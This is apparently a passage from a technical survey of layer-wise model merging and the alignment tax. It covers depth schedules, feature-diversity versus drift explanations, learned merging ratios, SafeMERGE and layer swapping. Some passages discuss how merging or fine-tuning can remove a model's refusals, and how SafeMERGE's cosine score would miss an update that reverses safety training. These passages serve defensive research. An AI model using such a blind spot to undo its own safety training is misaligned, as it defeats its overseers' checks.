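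The schedules above all rise with depth, but *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) uses one that peaks in the middle. It mixes versions of Llama-3-8B specialised in medicine or finance with Meta's chat version. The specialist's share follows the pattern 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 from bottom to top, so both ends of the network come from the chat version. For medicine, this mix scored 62.2 on specialist questions and gave safe answers to 92.3% of prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. A constant specialist share of 0.3 scored 61.7 and 88.5%, and a constant share of 0.7 scored 62.1 and 79.4%.

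The peaked schedule gives the specialist an average share of about 0.5, but the paper doesn't report a constant mix at 0.5. Such a mix would probably fall between the other two on safety, so the schedule's shape likely helped. But the paper's main method has no depth schedule. It adds the full updates of both models to the pretrained model, and it reached 98.3% on the same safety test with a specialist score of 61.3.

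*RegMean++* (2025) applied a more careful merging rule to one layer of a 12-layer transformer at a time and used simple averaging for the rest. The middle layers benefited more than the deep layers. This is only indirect evidence about averaging ratios, because it concerns where a better merging rule helps.

### Depth schedules on language models since 2025

Recent work on language models uses depth schedules more often than it tests them. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen chat models on German medical text, then mixed each one with its original to keep its ability to follow instructions. From the bottom of the network to the top, their ratio for the attention weights moves through 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, while the ratio for the feed-forward weights moves in the opposite direction. They used the same schedule throughout,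 so their results don't show whether it works better than a constant ratio.

Methods that calculate or learn a ratio for each layer offer indirect support for raising the ratio with depth. The coefficients learned in *Expert Merging* (2025) increase with depth in Mistral and, more mildly, in Qwen. Xia (2026) merged a mathematics model with one that writes long chains of reasoning in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*. Xia calculated each layer's ratio from the size of its update and the model's sensitivity to changes in it, and the ratios were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones.

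Ratios that rise with depth did not always produce better answers, however. In the 7-billion-weight models, Xia's ratios beat a single ratio on only two of six mathematics tests when nothing else changed. One of those improvements, from 20.0% to 26.7% on a contest with 30 problems, was two more correct answers. Xia got much larger gains by combining the ratios with a method that discards small weight changes, but that version also included other adjustments.

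Choosing the ratios freely does not always give the best results either. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, divided Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B into four equal blocks of layers and searched for a separate ratio for each block. The search included ratios that rise with depth in coarse steps and ratios that peak in the middle layers. It gave the best trade-offs between instruction following, mathematics and code when they merged three Llama models. In the other three comparisons, a method that resolves conflicts between individual weights did better.

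One case contradicts the idea that the top layers should get the largest ratios. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) concerns language models that reason about a user's tastes and then predict a rating. Merging the last several feed-forward layers worsened the balance between accuracy and efficiency, so the final method sets the feed-forward ratios to zero in layers 30–35. The paper's explanation is that these layers are especially sensitive to changes in how the model turns its reasoning into a rating.

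## Why averaging lower layers might help

The gain from averaging the lower layers has two main explanations. Lin and colleagues favour feature diversity, the idea that the starting model and the aligned model rely on partly different features, so a mix can use both sets. The other explanation is drift, meaning that preference training may change the lower layers in ways that add little reward and damage general skills, in which case averaging only undoes the damage. A theorem supports feature diversity, but it describes a much simpler network than a transformer, and its proof uses a formula for a different kind of averaging.

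### Weak features

The theory comes from work on image classifiers. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked why mixing a pretrained classifier with its fine-tuned version helps on pictures unlike the training pictures. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use for its prediction. An animal's shape is a reliable feature, but its background is unreliable because grass helps identify a cow only when the cows in the pictures stand on grass.

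In their illustration, the training pictures show black dogs on a floor, cows with dotted fur on grass, and brown camels on sand. One model learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both are then given a picture of a brown dog on grass. The model that uses background gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it answers "cow". The model that uses fur gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it answers "camel". Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the answer is "dog", which is correct. Averaging halves the wrong scores because the two models err toward different animals, but it leaves the score for dog unchanged because both models recognize the dog's shape.

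Lin, Tan and colleagues found many such cases in real data. On five altered versions of ImageNet, a pretrained CLIP model averaged 58.1% accuracy, its fine-tuned version 53.8% and a mix of their weights 63.0%. Part of the gain came from images that the mix classified correctly and both original models got wrong. Averaging can flip a prediction by chance, so they subtracted the reverse cases, in which both original models were right and the mix was wrong. These made up only about 0.5% of each dataset, and a substantial surplus of cases where only the mix was right remained.

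The mathematical version replaces background and fur with many weak features. During training, each feature always indicates the correct class. On a new input, it still does so unless it fails, which happens with probability p. A feature that fails indicates a random class, which may happen to be the correct one. A model that adds up many weak features makes a mistake only when many of them fail together and favour the same wrong class, which is less likely when the set of features is more varied.

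To test this, Lin, Tan and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits and made each patch a weak feature. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that two small networks with different initial weights had come to rely on different patches. At p = 0.8, the networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%. Adding their outputs together gave 55.3%, and adding the outputs of 16 networks gave about 65%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, leaving only one weak feature to learn, two networks scored 27.9% and 28.1%, and their combination scored 27.9%. This is good evidence that the variety of features caused the gain, though these tests combined the networks' outputs rather than their weights.

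### Proposition 5.1

Lin and colleagues extended the theory from one task to two. Task a stands for the other skills, such as translation, and task b for giving preferred answers. Model f_a plays the part of the starting model, and f_b that of the aligned model. Each selects n weak features in a single layer, and a linear classifier then adds up the evidence. The models have n_o of these features in common. The averaged model, f_avg, takes half of each, and its gain is

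ξ = ½[A_a(f_avg) − A_a(f_a) + A_b(f_avg) − A_b(f_b)]

where A_a and A_b are the accuracies on the two tasks. So ξ compares the mix with the specialist on each task and averages the differences.

The proposition compares two extreme cases:

- **Same labels.** Both tasks sort inputs into the same classes, so features that f_b learned are also evidence for task a. The gain is ξ(1).
- **Disjoint labels.** The tasks have no classes in common. The classifier in f_b has zero weights for the classes of task a, so its features cannot improve predictions there. In the proof, the gain ξ(2) is zero.

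The difference between them is

ξ(1) − ξ(2) = F_p(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p)√n) ≥ 0

F_p is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into an accuracy. The first term is the averaged model's accuracy when the labels are the same, and the second is a single model's accuracy. The two are equal when both models use exactly the same features (n_o = n).

The gain from averaging is therefore larger when the tasks overlap more and the models' features overlap less. Either kind of overlap can occur without the other. For example, two models can both recognise dogs, one by shape and the other by texture, or they can both use shape to recognise different animals.

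### A worked example

With two classes, F_p(x) is the standard normal distribution function Φ evaluated at x/√(p(2 − p)). When p = 0.9 and n = 20, a weak feature is right with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, barely better than chance.

Each feature counts as a vote of +1 for the correct class or −1 for the wrong one. The average vote is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. The sum of 20 votes has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √19.8 ≈ 4.45, so under a normal approximation a single model is right with probability Φ(2/4.45) ≈ 67.3%. An exact count, with ties split evenly, gives 67.1%.

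If the models share no features, the average has 40 separate votes. Their sum has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6.29, and accuracy rises to 73.7%. If the models share five features, those five votes count double. The mean is still 4, but the standard deviation grows to 7.04, and accuracy is 71.5%. If they share all 20, every vote counts double, so accuracy is the same as a single model's, 67.3%.

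These figures follow the proposition's formula and are too optimistic for preference training. The proof takes the accuracy of f_avg from the earlier paper's result on averaging the *outputs* of two models, but the alignment-tax paper defines f_avg as an average of weights, and the remedy for the alignment tax also averages weights.

The difference matters because the model multiplies two sets of weights, one that selects features and one that classifies. A feature that only one model uses gets a weight of ½ in each averaged set, so its product is ¼, compared with 1 for a feature that both models use. Averaging weights therefore gives shared features four times the influence of the others, while averaging outputs gives them twice the influence. The earlier paper has a separate formula for this case, and the last column of the table applies it to the example.

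| Features in common | Accuracy, outputs averaged | Accuracy, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| 15 | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Averaging two models' weights beats using a single model only if the two share fewer than half of their features. If they share between half and all of them, the averaged model does slightly worse. Uneven influence also lowers accuracy somewhat when the labels are disjoint, so tasks with the same labels still do better than tasks with disjoint labels. The proposition's ranking therefore still holds, but a gain is no longer guaranteed.

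The gain also shrinks when the mix is uneven. At the recommended α = 0.2, the features of f_b get a weight of 0.2² = 0.04 and those of f_a get 0.8² = 0.64, a ratio of 1 to 16. Even if the two models share no features, accuracy at this α is only 68.3%, one point above a single model.

Averaging weights looks better if the models also share reliable features, which the earlier paper includes and the later one leaves out. Part of the extra influence then goes to features that never fail. Lin, Tan and colleagues simulated two models with 5 reliable and 20 weak features each. The models shared four reliable features and one weak one. At p = 0.9, the single models scored about 94%, averaging their outputs scored 98.9%, and averaging their weights scored 99.9%. The researchers conjecture that real models overlap more in their reliable features than in their weak ones, but say they have no rigorous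 proof.

### From one layer to a transformer

Lin and colleagues apply the proposition to lower layers by analogy, since the proposition itself does not involve depth. Lower layers compute basic features, such as representations of words, that are useful both for translating a sentence and for writing an answer that people prefer. The two tasks are therefore similar at the lower layers, which resembles the case of the same labels, and diverge at higher layers, which resembles the case of disjoint labels. So the lower layers should gain most from averaging.

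This covers only the overlap between tasks. The gain also depends on how many features the two models share, and that number may be highest in the lower layers too. The aligned model began as a copy of the starting model, and if its lower layers still compute nearly the same features, the proposition predicts almost no gain there. Lin and colleagues did not measure feature diversity at any depth. Measuring it would be hard because, as Lin, Tan and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell on real data which features a model relies on, let alone how much two models rely on the same one. Without that measurement, the theory does not predict which layers gain most.

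The three-part experiment also matches the theorem poorly. It averaged the lower layers and kept the upper layers fully aligned. In the theory, this corresponds to averaging the feature selection and keeping the classifier of f_b. But that classifier has no weights for features that only f_a uses, so adding them changes nothing. In the worked example, a half-and-half mix of this kind scores 67.3% if the models share no features and 66.4% if they share five, and it can never beat f_b. A real aligned model inherits its upper layers from the starting model, and they probably still respond to many of the old features. That may be enough for the explanation to hold, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

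The two models should also be about equally confident. If one gives much more extreme scores, it dominates the average, and its mistakes go uncorrected. Lin, Tan and colleagues saw this in CLIP, where the fine-tuned model was highly overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. When they fine-tuned it with methods that restrain confidence, the averaged model improved from 63.0% to 64.9%. Part of that gain came from a better fine-tuned model, so they also tried keeping the original fine-tuned model and changing only the mixing ratio. Changing the ratio in the final layer alone left the result at 63.0%, while changing it in every layer gave 64.1%, with the ratio tuned on each test set. The imbalance therefore seems to affect the layers below the classifier as well.

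Chat models have the same problem. Hu and colleagues found that average confidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from around 40% in pretrained Gemma models to over 90% in the chat versions. If the theory carries over, an even mix of a pretrained model and its chat version would lean towards the chat version, which is one possible reason why small averaging ratios work well.

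### Lower-layer updates as drift

According to the drift account, training on a new task changes the lower layers more than the task requires, and these changes distort general features that other skills depend on. This explanation doesn't require a second set of features. Wang and colleagues based LiNeS on this idea and tested both claims on image classifiers. They shrank the lower layers' updates in steps while leaving the top layer's update unchanged. Even when they shrank the lower updates strongly, accuracy on the fine-tuning task hardly changed, while accuracy on other tasks rose towards the pretrained model's level.

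In at least some language models, fine-tuning changes the lower layers about as much as the other layers. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compared six copies of one model, each fine-tuned on reasoning in a different language. The updates were of similar size at every depth, but their directions agreed mainly in the middle layers, where the average cosine similarity was about 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Agreement was low at both ends of the network. Drift would produce low agreement, because unneeded changes would not tend to point the same way in every copy. However, lower layers also handle the words of a particular language, so each copy may have needed its own changes.

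Safety training also changes the lower layers. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found moderate and fairly even changes to the attention weights throughout the network. This finding fits either account, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it is necessary. But it is evidence against the simpler idea that averaging the lower layers is harmless because they hardly change.

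There is also evidence that lower-layer updates can be useful. Shrinking them in T5's encoder hurt performance on the target task, and in Zhu and colleagues' test the bottom layer alone produced nearly all of the gain from DPO. These results show that lower-layer updates are not always just drift, but it remains unclear how much of the lower-layer update in an ordinary aligned model is necessary.

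The plain version of the drift account does not explain why reward rose for OpenLLaMA. For that to happen, the lower-layer changes must have lowered reward, not merely failed to raise it. This could happen in rejection sampling, where the model imitates whole winning answers and may pick up habits that had nothing to do with why they won. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues halved the update to the first layer of the ImageNet models, with smaller reductions in higher layers, accuracy rose on ImageNet itself, the task the models were fine-tuned on.

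### What each explanation predicts

Averaging only the lower layers gives the aligned model at α = 1 and, at α = 0, a hybrid of the starting model's lower layers and the aligned model's remaining layers. The explanations differ mainly in their predictions for intermediate values of α.

| Observation | Feature diversity | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio for the lower layers | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
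| Other skills | Can exceed both ends | Return steadily to an earlier level |
| Reward | Can exceed both ends | Flat, or rising towards α = 0 if the changes were harmful |
| Questions that both ends get wrong | The mix gets some right | No particular gain |

The best evidence for diversity comes from mixes of whole models. The CLIP mix beat both of the models it combined by a wide margin on altered pictures. Some language models show the same pattern. On GPQA, Hu and colleagues got 33.0% from a mix of Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version, against 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the chat version. That lead is small, and they tried many ratios. The larger gains in the 12- and 27-billion-weight Gemma models are more convincing, since the best mixes there also beat the pretrained models, which restoring lost knowledge could not achieve by itself. But each of these mixes used the same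 ratio for every layer, so they don't show that the lower layers caused the gain, and Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why it occurs.

*BUMP* (2026) describes a related effect in pairs of small image classifiers. Matching the neurons of the two networks and then averaging their weights in different proportions produced small peaks in accuracy near both ends, where the average was mostly one network. Without the matching, the peaks were missing or much smaller. Neither network in these tests was trained from the other, so the gain could not have come from returning to an earlier model.

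The evidence specific to lower layers fits drift better. In Wang and colleagues' image classifiers, performance on other tasks recovered almost to its earlier level but did not exceed it, except slightly on the validation data used to set the scale.

Findings on answer variety don't fit either explanation neatly. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored blocks of neighbouring layers in chat models to their pretrained weights and asked the models for random digits or letters within a range. As they extended a block upwards from a fixed first layer, the answers generally became more varied and somewhat less often valid. This looks like a gradual return to the pretrained model. But the block that gave the most variety while keeping answers valid was in the middle of the network in Llama and Gemma, and ran from the middle to the top in Qwen. If the harmful changes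 were mostly in the lowest layers, restoring those layers should have worked best.

Restoring the lower layers does not guarantee a steady return to the earlier model's behaviour either. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) built hybrids with lower layers from the model before alignment and upper layers from the aligned model. In every setting, some dividing points between the layers produced a hybrid with less varied wording than the aligned model, even though the earlier model's wording is normally more varied than the aligned model's. Drift cannot explain this move away from the earlier behaviour, but a mismatch between lower and upper layers could.

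Drift is the better supported explanation for why lost skills return when the lower layers are moved back toward their earlier weights, while diversity has more support in cases where the averaged model outperforms both of the models it came from. Neither explanation has been tested directly on OpenLLaMA. Its reward and skills rose together, which is equally consistent with diversity and with earlier lower-layer changes that had harmed both.

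### An experiment to separate them

Finding that an intermediate ratio works best would not show that feature diversity is the cause, because overshooting during training could produce the same result. Overshooting is a form of drift in which part of the change was useful. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.60, and preference training moves it from 0.50 to 0.70. Averaging the two gives exactly 0.60, while each original is off by 0.10, so the mix beats both without combining any features.

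A useful test would therefore need more than the three-part experiment. It could use several preference-training runs from the same θ0 to give the results error bars. For each aligned model, the researchers would vary the averaging ratio of the lower third from 0 to 1, keep the upper layers fixed, and measure reward and other skills at each ratio. They would also train some models with the lower third frozen. If the lower-layer changes are unneeded, a frozen model should do as well as the best average. If the average benefits from having new features alongside the old ones, the frozen model should do worse, because its lower layers never learn new features.

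If training overshot, the frozen model would also do worse, because it would lack the useful part of the change. Ruling out an overshoot would require measuring the features directly. The aligned model and the hybrid with a fully restored lower third differ only in their lower layers. Removing words or phrases from a prompt and comparing how much each model's answer changes would show whether they rely on different clues, much like blacking out the coloured patches. If feature diversity explains the gains, they should be largest where the clues differ most, among pairs with lower-layer updates of similar size, whereas overshooting predicts no such link.

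## Learning ratios from task data, hidden states or safety measures

A fixed schedule sets every ratio in advance. Researchers can instead fit the ratios to the skills the mixed model should have, but this requires data for those skills, and preference training can damage more skills than anyone could list. Methods for related merging problems need much less data, but their developers did not test them on the alignment tax.

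### Fitting ratios to a single skill

AdaMerging, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines models trained on different tasks by adding their updates to a shared pretrained model. Each update has its own coefficient, either one for the whole network or one per layer, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers. In its original form the method needs no labelled answers. It lowers the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled inputs:

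H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. With three possible answers, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. Confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones, so low entropy is used as a substitute for accuracy.

Entropy is an imperfect substitute because it is the same whichever answer gets the 0.90. *Expert Merging* raises this objection and adds that minimising entropy can make a model overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The problem is worse for chat models, which Hu and colleagues found to be overconfident. If an aligned model is also more confident than its starting model, minimising entropy would favour large averaging ratios whether or not they restored the lost skills.

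Entropy can still be useful for learning merging ratios. In *CoMerge*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted AdaMerging to text generation by minimising the average entropy of the tokens in the model's own answers. When they merged five specialist models, this version beat every other method they compared except the one they proposed.

Lin and colleagues tried a different version of AdaMerging on OpenLLaMA-3B. They fitted 26 ratios, one per layer, to labelled reading comprehension data, with the average ratio set to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The mixes did poorly on common sense, which the data did not cover. They report this only as plotted curves, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was.

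For example, suppose the full update to the lower half of a network lowers its reading score by 4 points, and the full update to the upper half lowers its common sense score by 4 points. Each loss is proportional to the ratio used for that half. If the average ratio must be 0.5, uniform averaging loses 2 points on each skill. A search based only on reading scores sets the lower ratio to 0 and the upper ratio to 1, which loses nothing on reading but all 4 points on common sense.

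Adding common-sense data would solve the problem in this example but not in general. Lin and colleagues point out that preference training can erode a wide range of skills, and that collecting data for all of them is impractical. Some abilities have no obvious training set, such as in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Others are easy to overlook, such as unpredictability, which West and Potts found that tuned models had lost.

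However, Lin and colleagues' test does not isolate missing data as the cause. Their own method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging, uses only preference-training data and performed better across skills, but it also fits only three ratios by default, which leaves much less room to trade one skill for another. A fairer comparison would fit three ratios to the reading data, or 26 to the preference data.

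### Using the original models as teachers

Labels matter less if the ratios can be learned by matching the original models' behaviour. This would suit the alignment tax, the loss of skills during preference training, because the model from before that training still has those skills. It can translate sentences itself, so a researcher needs suitable prompts but no reference translations.

Four recent studies use the original models in this way, but none measures recovery after preference training. *Expert Merging* combines models specialized in different subjects, as do Zheng and colleagues. *QA-Merging* (Zhong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) restores language skills to models that control robots.

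| Study | Goal of the fit | Data | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMerging, original form | Confident predictions | Unlabelled inputs from each task | One per task, or one per task and layer |
| AdaMerging as tested by Lin and colleagues | Correct reading answers | Labelled reading questions | 26 |
| *Expert Merging* | The same activations and outputs as each specialist | 5–10 unlabelled inputs per task | One per specialist and layer |
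| Zheng and colleagues | Answers like a specialist's, unlike a crude merge's | 1,000 prompts per specialist | 1,445 |
| Zhong and colleagues | The activations of whichever model suits the question | 128 questions with known answers | Two per weight in eight layers |
| Aissi and colleagues | The language of one model and the actions of the other | 5,000 captions and 5,000 robot examples | About 381,600 |

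*Expert Merging* fits its coefficients by comparing the merged model with the relevant specialist on the same input. On a maths question, for example, the merged model's activations and next-token probabilities should resemble those of the maths specialist. A penalty keeps each coefficient close to its starting value, which comes from an earlier merge with one tuned coefficient per specialist. Users can weight the tasks to favour one specialist over another. Ten inputs can be enough because each supplies thousands of activations to match, rather than the single right answer a label would give.

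An extended version splits the most important layers into chunks with separate coefficients. On InternVL2.5, a small model that handles pictures and text, this version averaged 58.45 on tests of five skills, compared with 56.96 for the best earlier merging method and 57.66 for one model trained on all the data together. Each tested skill had its own specialist model and calibration inputs, so the result doesn't show what happens to skills that weren't included.

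### Learning from a bad merge

Zheng and colleagues use DPO to adjust only the merging coefficients, with preference pairs built from model answers rather than human judgements. For each prompt, the preferred answer comes from the relevant specialist, and the rejected answer comes from a crude merge that adds 0.4 times every specialist's update. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 289 blocks of weights that can be merged, so five specialists require 1,445 coefficients.

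The merged model's scores are relative to the specialists', so 1.0 means it fully kept a skill. Its average across safety, instruction following, maths, coding and multilingual questions was 0.9968. Adding the updates with a single tuned coefficient scored 0.9538. DPO on all the weights reached 0.9983 but used 2.5 times as much GPU time.

Varying the coefficients within the network explains only part of this gain, since the method still scored 0.9822 with just five coefficients, one per specialist. Some of the remaining lead over simple addition may come from pruning, because Zheng and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each update. The method also did less well on smaller models, beating the best rival by 0.005 on Llama-3.2-3B and roughly tying with it on Gemma-2-2B.

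The rejected answers also affected the result. Training the coefficients only to imitate the specialists gave 0.9842, and taking the rejected answers from the original unspecialised model gave 0.9497. For the alignment tax, a comparable pair might use the starting model's translation of a sentence as the preferred answer and a worse translation by the aligned model as the rejected one. This would again require translation prompts, so it would protect only the skills that someone had thought to write prompts for.

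The learned coefficients for instruction following were larger in the lower and middle layers, while those for safety, coding and multilingual questions rose in the later layers. A rule such as LiNeS, which raises every update's share with depth, would fit some of these skills but not instruction following. These patterns come from a single model, and Zheng and colleagues present them as exploratory.

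### Calibrating the layers that differ most

Zhong and colleagues fit coefficients only for the layers where their two models' activations differ most. They ran two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one that reasons at length and one that reasons briefly, on the same maths problems and measured the cosine distance between their activations at every layer. The eight most different layers, mostly in the middle and upper part of the network, had an average distance of 0.046, modestly higher than the 0.035 average for the rest. As with Chaudhury's patching results, a large effect at one layer does not show that the layer's own weights cause it.

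In the chosen layers, every weight has its own pair of coefficients, hundreds of millions in total, so the mixing is much finer than in layer-wise averaging. To choose the better model for each question, Zhong and colleagues sampled 12 answers from each model and preferred the one that was right more often or, in a tie, gave shorter answers. They then fitted the coefficients to move the merged model's activations towards those of the preferred model and away from those of the other. The remaining layers get a plain average followed by a correction matrix, so the final model is not purely a mix of weights.

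On seven tests of maths and science, the merged model averaged 44.9% accuracy with 2,404 tokens per answer. The long-reasoning model averaged 44.3% with 8,162 tokens, and plain averaging reached 42.5% with 2,559. More than half of the improvement over plain averaging came from AIME24, a 30-problem contest that was also one of the three sources of calibration questions. On the following year's contest, both merges scored 20.0%.

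Overlap with the calibration questions cannot fully explain the gains. With two Qwen3 models of 4 billion weights each, accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 73.5% for plain averaging, and about half of that gain came from the later contest. Calibrating more than eight layers in the smaller model improved results slightly, so leaving layers out mainly saves computation.

### When one ratio per layer is too coarse

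Of the four studies, the robot study is closest to the alignment tax problem because it mixes a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. PaliGemma-3B answers questions about pictures. π0.5, which was built from PaliGemma-3B and fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, can operate a robot arm but can barely describe what the camera shows. Aissi and colleagues mixed the two to try to get both skills in one model.

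Uniform averaging did not work with π0-FAST, another robot model descended from PaliGemma. The averaged model completed no tasks when the robot model's share was 0.7 or less. At 0.9, it completed 5% to 17% of tasks, depending on the task set, and had lost nearly all its language skill.

Aissi and colleagues therefore divided the update more finely. A singular value decomposition splits the update Δ to a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

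Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the pattern detected in the layer's input, u is the pattern added to its output, and σ is the strength. Aissi and colleagues learned a separate ratio between 0 and 1 for each part of the update in all 602 weight matrices. For comparison, they also learned one ratio per matrix with the same objective.

| Model | Questions about pictures (%) | Caption score | Robot tasks completed (%) |
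|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 33.6 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 88–96 |
| Mix, one ratio per matrix | 38.2 | 28.1 | 3–6 |
| Mix, one ratio per part | 48.7 | 29.5 | 88–93 |

The ranges cover three sets of robot tasks. One ratio per matrix restored much of the language skill but destroyed robot control. On average, the finer ratios were zero for the 200 largest parts of each update and peaked at about 0.8 near the thousandth largest. This suggests that robot control depended on many small changes, while the largest changes did most of the harm to language. A single ratio per matrix cannot remove the large parts and keep the small ones.

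This is a reason for caution about layer-wise averaging, but robot training may be a much harder case than preference training. Lin and colleagues' curves for uniform averaging show no such collapse. Aissi and colleagues report the coarser mix at only one balance between language and control. Weighting control more heavily would presumably have preserved more of it but less of the language ability.

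Their language data consisted of captions that PaliGemma wrote for pictures of robot scenes, yet the mix also recovered most of PaliGemma's ability to answer questions about ordinary photographs. This result is more encouraging than that of Lin and colleagues' test with reading and common sense, because data for one skill brought back a related one.

The objective may be part of the reason. One term rewarded the mix for giving the captions a high probability, and another penalised differences from PaliGemma's full set of next-token probabilities. The caption score fell from 29.5 to 21.9 without the first term and to 7.9 without the second. For preference training, matching the starting model's probabilities on varied text might likewise protect more skills than fitting the ratios to correct answers.

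### Choosing layers by a safety measurement

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses a measurement to choose which layers to mix, without fitting a ratio for each one. The method repairs chat models after ordinary fine-tuning. Even training on harmless material, such as school maths, can make a chat model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

Their method works on each fine-tuned weight matrix separately:

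1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat version's. The difference, V, stands for the changes that made the model safe, although it also contains everything else the chat version learned.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying along those changes.
3. Score the fine-tuning update ΔW by the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the score is below a threshold, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔS, where ΔS is the update of a second copy trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

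Suppose V contains the single direction (1, 0), so that C keeps the first coordinate and removes the second. The update (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule mixes this update with the safe one. The update (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its projection, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

The update (−0.8, 0.6) also scores 0.8, even though it points against the safety direction, because CΔW has the same minus sign. The score cannot be negative. Djuhera and colleagues describe a low score as a sign that an update is unrelated or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula detects only unrelated updates, so an update that exactly reversed the safety training could pass.

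The rule nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They fine-tuned two attention matrices per layer with LoRA. With thresholds of about 0.7, the rule mixed 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows accuracy on school maths and the share of answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, both in per cent.

| Model | Maths, original | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, SafeMERGE | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, SafeMERGE |
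|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Results were similar with a second set of harmful prompts and with a second fine-tuning task, medical questions. The tests used only direct requests, not attempts to trick the model into answering. Djuhera and colleagues tried different thresholds and mixing weights on the same maths and safety tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

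It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers. Mixing all layers of the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 with its original chat version gave 77.1% on maths and 13.5% unsafe answers, both worse than SafeMERGE. But SafeMERGE also mixed in a safer model, a safety-trained copy that gave about 6% unsafe answers, compared with 11.3% for the original chat version.

Another variant chose matrices by the size of the change instead of its direction. It gave 17.4% unsafe answers and cut maths accuracy to 42.1%, far below even the original model. Something in this variant evidently damaged the network, so it is a poor test of the selection rule. A better test raised the threshold until the rule mixed every matrix with the safe copy. Safety improved but maths accuracy fell, so leaving some matrices alone did preserve skill.

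### The risk of choosing ratios by skill

In the SafeMERGE experiments, the earlier chat model was the safer one, so moving the weights back towards it restored refusals. After preference training on harmlessness, the later model is the safer one, so averaging it with the starting model to reduce the alignment tax may remove refusals along with the damage to other skills. Djuhera and colleagues did not test this, but Hu and colleagues' mixes became more toxic as they moved towards the pretrained model.

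Skill tests would reveal little about a loss of safety. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on maths, its maths score rose by 4.4 points, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.1 to 62.8 and its instruction-following score fell from 78.3 to 78.1. Unsafe answers rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. A search that ranked models by those three skills would have placed the fine-tuned model above the original.

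Zheng and colleagues' comparison of merging methods includes a milder case. One method that uses no data reached 102.5% of the maths specialist's score, the highest in the comparison, but only 92.2% of the safety specialist's. Their own method, whose training data included safety prompts, reached 103.4% of the safety specialist's score.

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness combines them in one number, so an averaged model could gain reward by being more helpful while refusing fewer dangerous requests. A separate safety check would count the unsafe answers from each candidate set of ratios and discard any set that produces more than the aligned model does. It should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

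## Taking whole layers from one model or the other

Layer swapping is the extreme case of layer-wise averaging, in which every ratio is 0 or 1, so each layer of the new model comes unchanged from one of the two originals. These hybrids often work surprisingly well. However, researchers have mostly built them for purposes such as making a chat model's answers more varied or transferring mathematical skill from English to Swahili, rather than to reduce the alignment tax, and the main experiments did not measure preference reward.

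### Why a hybrid can work

Training adapts each layer to the numbers it receives from the layer below, so a layer moved into another model could easily receive input it can't use. The design of transformers reduces this risk, because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + f(x)

Here x is the layer's input, a list of numbers, and f(x) is what the layer adds to it. The next layer still receives x as part of its input, whichever model f comes from.

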